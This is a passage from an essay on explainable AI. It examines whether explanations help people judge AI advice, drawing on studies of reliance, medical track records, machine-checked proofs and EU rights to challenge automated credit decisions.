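| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 63 | 5 | 68 | 88 |

The clerk is correct after following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the first row has 56 + 18 = 74 correct answers. With the persuasive explanation, the clerk follows seven more pieces of right advice and seven more of wrong advice. The clerk would probably report trusting the program more, but gets the same number of answers right. With the explanation that exposes errors, the clerk still follows advice 68 times but gets 88 answers right. A researcher who measured only trust, or only how often the clerk agreed with the program, would choose the persuasive explanation even though it leads to fewer correct answers.

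If the program were right about 95 loans instead of 70, explanations would improve the results just by persuading people to follow it blindly. Many early successes may have come about this way. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations brought people's results closer to the AI's, but in each the AI would have done better alone. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.6 per cent for people helped by the AI and 87.0 per cent for the AI alone.

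### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was linear, and its simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area. Some people saw these figures and others saw only the predictions. Another version used eight features. The predictions were the same for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

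People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they seem to have understood it. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the mismatch and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. The table shows whether people who could see the model's workings corrected such predictions less than people who couldn't.

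| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people correct the clear model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

The researchers think the extra figures overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since an independent first estimate or a direct warning would draw people's attention back to the flat.

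This result is a problem for the fourth premise because the explanation was so good. The formula was the model itself, so it was completely faithful, and it used familiar features such as the number of bathrooms. Most people could presumably work out that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom flat. Jacovi and colleagues say that people gain warranted trust in a model when they understand its reasoning and it matches their prior idea of good reasoning. Here people could read the model and probably had the right idea, but many didn't compare the two until somebody prompted them.

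The clear formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They chose the unusual flats by looking at the weight on bathrooms and working out where it would go wrong, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. They had time to study the model and were looking for its weaknesses. A bank's auditor is in much the same position, while a clerk with a queue of applicants is more like the participants.

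### Reasons for right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test than the earlier studies, so they matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Their 1,626 recruits judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 per cent of reviews and 65 per cent of logic questions. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some saw an explanation too, which was a highlighted word or phrase for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. People judging reviews earned an additional bonus only if they reached 90 per cent accuracy, so nobody could earn it by always agreeing with the AI.

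On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's advice and confidence they reached 89 per cent, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects offset each other in the overall figure. The explanations had the same opposite effects on the logic questions. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than those chosen by the AI.

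The logic questions come closest to a test of symbolic explanations, because their arguments were written in ordinary sentences. But the arguments came from a test-preparation book and one of the researchers, not from the AI, so they couldn't be faithful to its reasoning. A real trace might have contained a visible error, as a defender of symbolic AI could fairly object. The experiment with flats weakens this objection, because people there saw the model's real formula, which contained a visible error, and still missed it.

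Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the experiment and confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have. But this worsened their results only slightly, and those results were still far below the best they could have achieved. Which advice people follow can matter more than how much of it they follow. The invented clerk, for example, can get either 74 or 88 answers right by following 68 pieces of advice, depending on which pieces they are.

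### Combining the studies

In their meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in their abstract and weak in their results section, and "weak" seems more accurate. Squaring the correlation suggests that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results differed a great deal between studies.

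Even a strong correlation would have provided little evidence about the fourth premise. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The combined figure can't separate trust in systems that deserved it from trust in systems that didn't. Designers should want a good explanation of a bad system to lower trust.

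*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used 27 articles to measure whether people made correct decisions. Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with similar advice without an explanation. The smaller gain is less than one percentage point if scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gain from adding an explanation was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Most of the benefit apparently comes from the advice, and weaker studies make explanations look better than they are.

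Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, but didn't treat symbolic explanations as a separate type, so we can't tell from this whether they are better than others. Haag grouped *anchors*, which are rules that give the conditions sufficient to keep a prediction the same, with counterfactuals, which describe what would change it. Atf and Lewis included 20 studies of decision trees but didn't report the results of those studies separately.

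The individual experiments don't fill this gap either. A proper test of the fourth premise would compare rules with other kinds of explanation when some of the advice is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's weights, and Bansal and colleagues used highlights and written arguments. Cau and Spano studied loan approval and job screening, but they compared feature-based explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model, and the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of how people did. Sreedharan and colleagues' Sokoban players did better with a symbolic explanation than with a saliency map, but none of them received a wrong explanation.

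### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, which makes it more important to distinguish between persuading people and helping them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts of how other AI systems had reached their decisions. People felt they understood more in all seven scenarios, and their reported trust rose significantly in six. Trust rose more among people who already used AI often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), full explanations of an AI's comments on computer code raised the average trust score from 3.41 to 3.99. Both studies measured how people felt, so these results are compatible with either of the explanations in the clerk's table.

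Explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in neuroradiology, the reading of brain and spine scans, in which GPT-4's detailed and fluent reasons led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong, because they took the fluency as a sign of competence. The paper also cites an experiment in which people dealt best with an AI's mistakes when they had the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. It recommends making users answer a question, such as why the advice might be wrong, before they can accept it. This resembles the first estimate in the third experiment with flats.

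Some researchers now observe what people do instead of asking how they feel. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two forms of counterfactual explanation. From a single-point counterfactual, a loan applicant might learn that an income of 31,250 would have been enough, while an interval counterfactual would show a range of incomes that would have been enough. Only the intervals significantly increased people's reliance on the AI, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Observing reliance gives better evidence than a questionnaire, but more reliance is an improvement only if the extra advice people follow is right.

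### When checking is cheap

The best defence of explanations is that most of the ones tested in the experiments gave people nothing they could easily check. Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is not a prime number. If it highlights the last digit, or writes a confident paragraph about the properties of large numbers, the reader is no closer to knowing whether it is right. But if it says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication. A wrong answer would fail this check, so the explanation helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

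*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) accounts for the conflicting results by arguing that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the AI's answer. In some studies, explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone did better still. The paper warns that these explanations may simply have induced blind trust. In a smaller group of studies, people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) accept that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong advice in earlier experiments, but deny that this has to happen. They argue that if people accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort, an explanation that makes checking easier should lead them to check more.

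The Sokoban result fits this account, because a player who reads that the switch must be on can try it at once. So does some of the evidence on *outcome feedback*, where people learn the correct answer after each decision and can find out when the AI tends to fail. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.3, but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit.

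Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it within the experiment, so something else about those 10 may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants also learned the right answer after every review, and explanations still didn't raise their overall accuracy. Feedback probably helps most where the AI's mistakes are easy to recognise, as they were with the books.

Loans are a hard case for this defence because a clerk can check every line of the bank's trace and still not know whether the applicant would have repaid. In arithmetic, checking the reasoning also checks the answer.

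The fourth premise therefore needs to be narrower. The ability to check a decision warrants trust only if someone does check it, knows what a mistake would look like, and would withdraw their trust on finding one. An auditor who studies the rules for a week can meet these conditions, and so can an applicant checking their own income, which they may know better than the bank does. If the trace lists an income of 28,000 and the applicant earns 38,000, the applicant will see the error immediately and can prove it with a payslip. The experiments on flats and reviews didn't test this use of an explanation, because participants had correct information about each case and had to judge only the AI's conclusion.

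## Grounds for trust other than understanding

A bank can use records of earlier loans to check how often its predictions come true, whether a rule or a network made them. A trace of how the system reached a prediction cannot show this.

### A good track record

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they don't fully understand. He was answering the demand that a program justify its advice from the principles of its field, which Swartout had made of expert systems. Structural engineers can meet that demand because they know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge, but doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood they still weren't sure why it helped.

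Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common in this group than in the comparison group.

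London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, testing matters more than explaining. Suppose an opaque program finds 92 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans and a readable one finds 85. A hospital that chooses the readable program will miss seven more cancers in every 100. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", but doesn't recommend trusting a program just because it scores well. London recommends that regulators permit each system only for tasks on which somebody has measured its accuracy, and that hospitals compare it with ordinary care in trials and keep checking it in use.

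A well-known argument for readable medical models concerns a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die given the usual care, and that nobody had tested whether it could identify who needed care most. This reply seems only partly convincing, because a trial could have exposed the problem, but the readable model exposed it before any patient was at risk.

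Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical programs with a theory called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek had earlier set out for computer simulations. A doctor is justified in believing a program's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor using a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy needn't follow the calculation but does need evidence that the program is reliable. Developers can provide some of this evidence by comparing the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and by testing whether a result depends on one poor simplification in the model. The history of similar programs and the judgement of experts also count as evidence.

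Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. If a hospital buys a second program that explains the first with a heat map or a decision tree, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against explanations from a separate model, and it fits the finding that some saliency maps look much the same for a trained network and one with random weights. The argument does not apply to the bank's rule, which needs no second program to explain it.

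A track record also has to be long. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about

3/*n*

A hundred correct results are compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 per cent. To show that a dosing program goes wrong less than once in 10,000 patients, a hospital would need about 30,000 results without a mistake.

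### What the record leaves out

The formula assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that diagnoses severe cancer more readily in patients who live near a toxic factory. It is right to do so until the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. After that, people from the area may have surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks much like one whose life the surgery saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials could reveal the mistake.

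They also point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many programs change as they receive new data. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A record is therefore good evidence about one version of a system, used on one kind of patient in one period. Someone who could read the factory program would have an advantage, since a line mentioning the postcode would give them a reason to ask what had changed there.

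An average can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose a bank's network is right about 95 per cent of 10,000 applicants. It could be right about 97 per cent of 9,500 employees but only 57 per cent of 500 self-employed people. Separate figures for the two groups would show this, but someone has to suspect that the difference matters before calculating them. Even a good figure for self-employed people would not identify the individuals the network had misjudged.

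Lending records are also incomplete, because the bank learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If the network wrongly refused every florist, the records would contain no repayments by florists, and the bank couldn't detect the mistake from them. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept that some of those loans will not be repaid.

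Durán and Jongsma hold that a program's reliability can justify believing its result without justifying any particular action. In one of their examples, a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who both put safety first respond differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

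Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque program may make value judgements that patients can't see. A recommendation for chemotherapy could depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and a patient who can't examine the program can't object to that judgement. Durán and Jongsma propose that the program rank suitable treatments and list the risks of each. This gives the patient a choice, but the ranking may still depend on the same judgement.

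Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that patients benefit from a program only if doctors interpret its output well, so London's charge of lethal prejudice could apply instead to a preference for the most accurate black box. The experiments on reliance support this argument only modestly, because explanations have on average added little to the accuracy of people's decisions.

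If a bank tells a refused loan applicant that its network is right 95 times in 100, the applicant can't tell whether this refusal was one of the other five, which figure in the application to correct or what to do before applying again. The bank can reasonably care about the average because it manages thousands of loans, but the applicant is concerned with only one.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

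In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of a single result by having a small program check every step of the proof. They then don't have to rely on average performance or on whoever found the result.

Take a puzzle in which each whole number from 1 to 5 must be red or blue. Whenever two numbers add up to a third, the three must not all be the same colour, and adding a number to itself counts. The numbers from 1 to 4 are easy: make 1 and 4 red, and 2 and 3 blue. With 5 included the puzzle is impossible, and the proof needs only two lines:

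1. The number 1 is not red.
2. The number 1 is not blue.

To check the first line, the program makes 1 red and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red. Then 1 + 3 = 4 forces 3 to be blue, and 1 + 4 = 5 forces 5 to be blue. But 2 + 3 = 5, and all three are blue, so 1 can't be red. The second line works the same way with the colours swapped.

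Checking the lines of a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding them took a great deal. The checker can therefore be short enough for experts to examine in full. The program that found the proof can be very large and have many faults, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

The *Boolean Pythagorean triples* problem applies the same kind of rule to squares, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved it by computer in 2016. They found a colouring for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits, so their program couldn't try them all and instead split the problem into about a million cases and eliminated each by logic. The proof filled 200 terabytes. A person reading a megabyte a day, roughly one long book, would need more than half a million years to finish it.

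Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked the proof again with a program that they had proved correct. They also proved that the logical formula expressed the original question about squares. Mathematicians can therefore be confident of the answer even though nobody has followed the whole argument. Every step is symbolic and simple, but reading the steps wouldn't give anyone a memorable reason why the limit is 7,825.

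AI systems now find important proofs themselves. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their computer-checked proof shows that, under a smooth outside force, speeds in the equations of fluid flow can become infinite. As with AlphaProof, mathematicians can rely on the finished proof without knowing why the agents tried a particular step.

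That guarantee covers only the formal statement. The September theorem is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it and leaves open what happens without one. Terence Tao described in November how Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge settled that question with another proof, which was heavily AI-assisted.

Outside mathematics, the gap between a formal statement and what people want is usually wider. Marra and colleagues warn that a system can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user intended. They discuss *shields*, which compare an AI agent's proposed actions with a formal specification and block or repair any that violate it. A shield could stop a delivery robot from entering any area marked as wet, but this would keep the robot off wet floors only if its sensors recognised them.

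We can still prove useful facts about a network that people find hard to read. In the toy loan network, a higher income can only lower h1, which counts against the applicant, and raise h2, which counts in the applicant's favour. So the network will never turn an approval into a refusal because someone earns more. This holds for every applicant, including kinds that no test has covered, and we can prove it without knowing what h2 represents. The proof doesn't show that the network predicts repayment well, or that the bank has the right income on file. Proofs of this kind are also far harder for a network with billions of weights.

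Some mathematicians think the race for checked results neglects the real goal of their subject, which is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems but described solving them as only a proxy for that goal. Mathematicians could once assume that whoever solved a famous problem had found ideas that others could learn from and use elsewhere. A checked proof doesn't guarantee this. The medallists' objection is not about whether the theorems are true, and it may not matter to an engineer who needs only the answer. It matters more to a researcher who hoped to learn how to solve the next problem.

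### A right to challenge the decision

European law gives a refused applicant a way to dispute the decision, which a track record or a proof does not. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a dispute in case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

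The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to Data Protection Hub, a collection of case law, the Court interpreted this to mean that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a full account of every step is enough.

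As the law firm CMS explains, the Court wanted the explanation to help people use their other GDPR rights, which are to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to challenge the decision. An explanation can't do this unless it is concise and intelligible. If the bank sent the applicant the three formulas of the toy network, it would disclose the whole calculation, but most applicants would still not know what to dispute.

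The ruling is almost as awkward for symbolic systems. A trace with hundreds of lines describes every step, so it could fail the Court's test even if each line were in plain English. The bank's misleading letter would fail because the rule it quoted was not the procedure the bank had applied. The clerk's answer comes much closer to passing. The Court accepted that it can be informative to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, and the clerk could use the neural network's figure to say that an income of 31,250 would have secured the loan.

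A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. If it objects to disclosure, it has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

These GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

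Article 86 covers credit scoring. But it doesn't give companies detailed instructions on how to comply, according to a manual that the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote for an Austrian ministry. The Court's reading of the GDPR is probably the best available guide.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but it is unlikely to help a loan applicant yet. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scorers as high-risk. Until those rules apply, there are arguably no high-risk systems of this kind for Article 86 to cover. Even then, the Act will generally apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly,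 so a bank that kept its old scoring program might not owe an explanation under Article 86.

### How these grounds compare with understanding

| Ground for trust | What it protects against | Who can use it | Where it needs symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | A system that is wrong too often | Anyone with the outcomes of many similar cases | In the names of the outcomes and groups that people count |
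| Machine-checked proof | Any exception to the formal statement | Anyone who can read the statement and trusts the checker | In the statement and in every step of the proof |
| Legal recourse | A mistake or injustice in one person's case | The person affected, after the decision | In the explanation, though not in the system |
| Understanding | Bad reasons, including ones that no test has revealed | People with the time and knowledge to study the system | In the system's own steps, or in a faithful account of them |

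Proof and legal recourse rely on different properties of symbols. A proof checker requires symbols to be discrete, but they don't need a meaning that people share. It would work just as well with G0018 in place of "income", although somebody has to know what G0018 stands for to see what the theorem is about. An applicant who wants to challenge a bank's refusal most needs words that both sides understand in the same way. The word "income" in the bank's letter is useful to the applicant as long as it truthfully describes what the bank did, even if a network made the decision by multiplying vectors.

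Trusting a system on its track record requires the least insight into its internal workings, which is why this ground suits large neural networks so well. Most people also trust doctors on this ground, though doctors' hunches are no easier to inspect. Such trust can be warranted, provided that people keep checking the results and would rely on the system less if the results got worse.

None of the alternatives would be sure to catch the bank that refuses every florist. The repayment records contain no florists, and nobody is likely to ask for a proof that the network treats florists fairly unless they already suspect it doesn't. Any florist could demand an explanation, but it would cover only one refusal, and most florists would probably not ask. If the bank used readable rules, an auditor could find "refuse if the applicant is a florist" in an afternoon.
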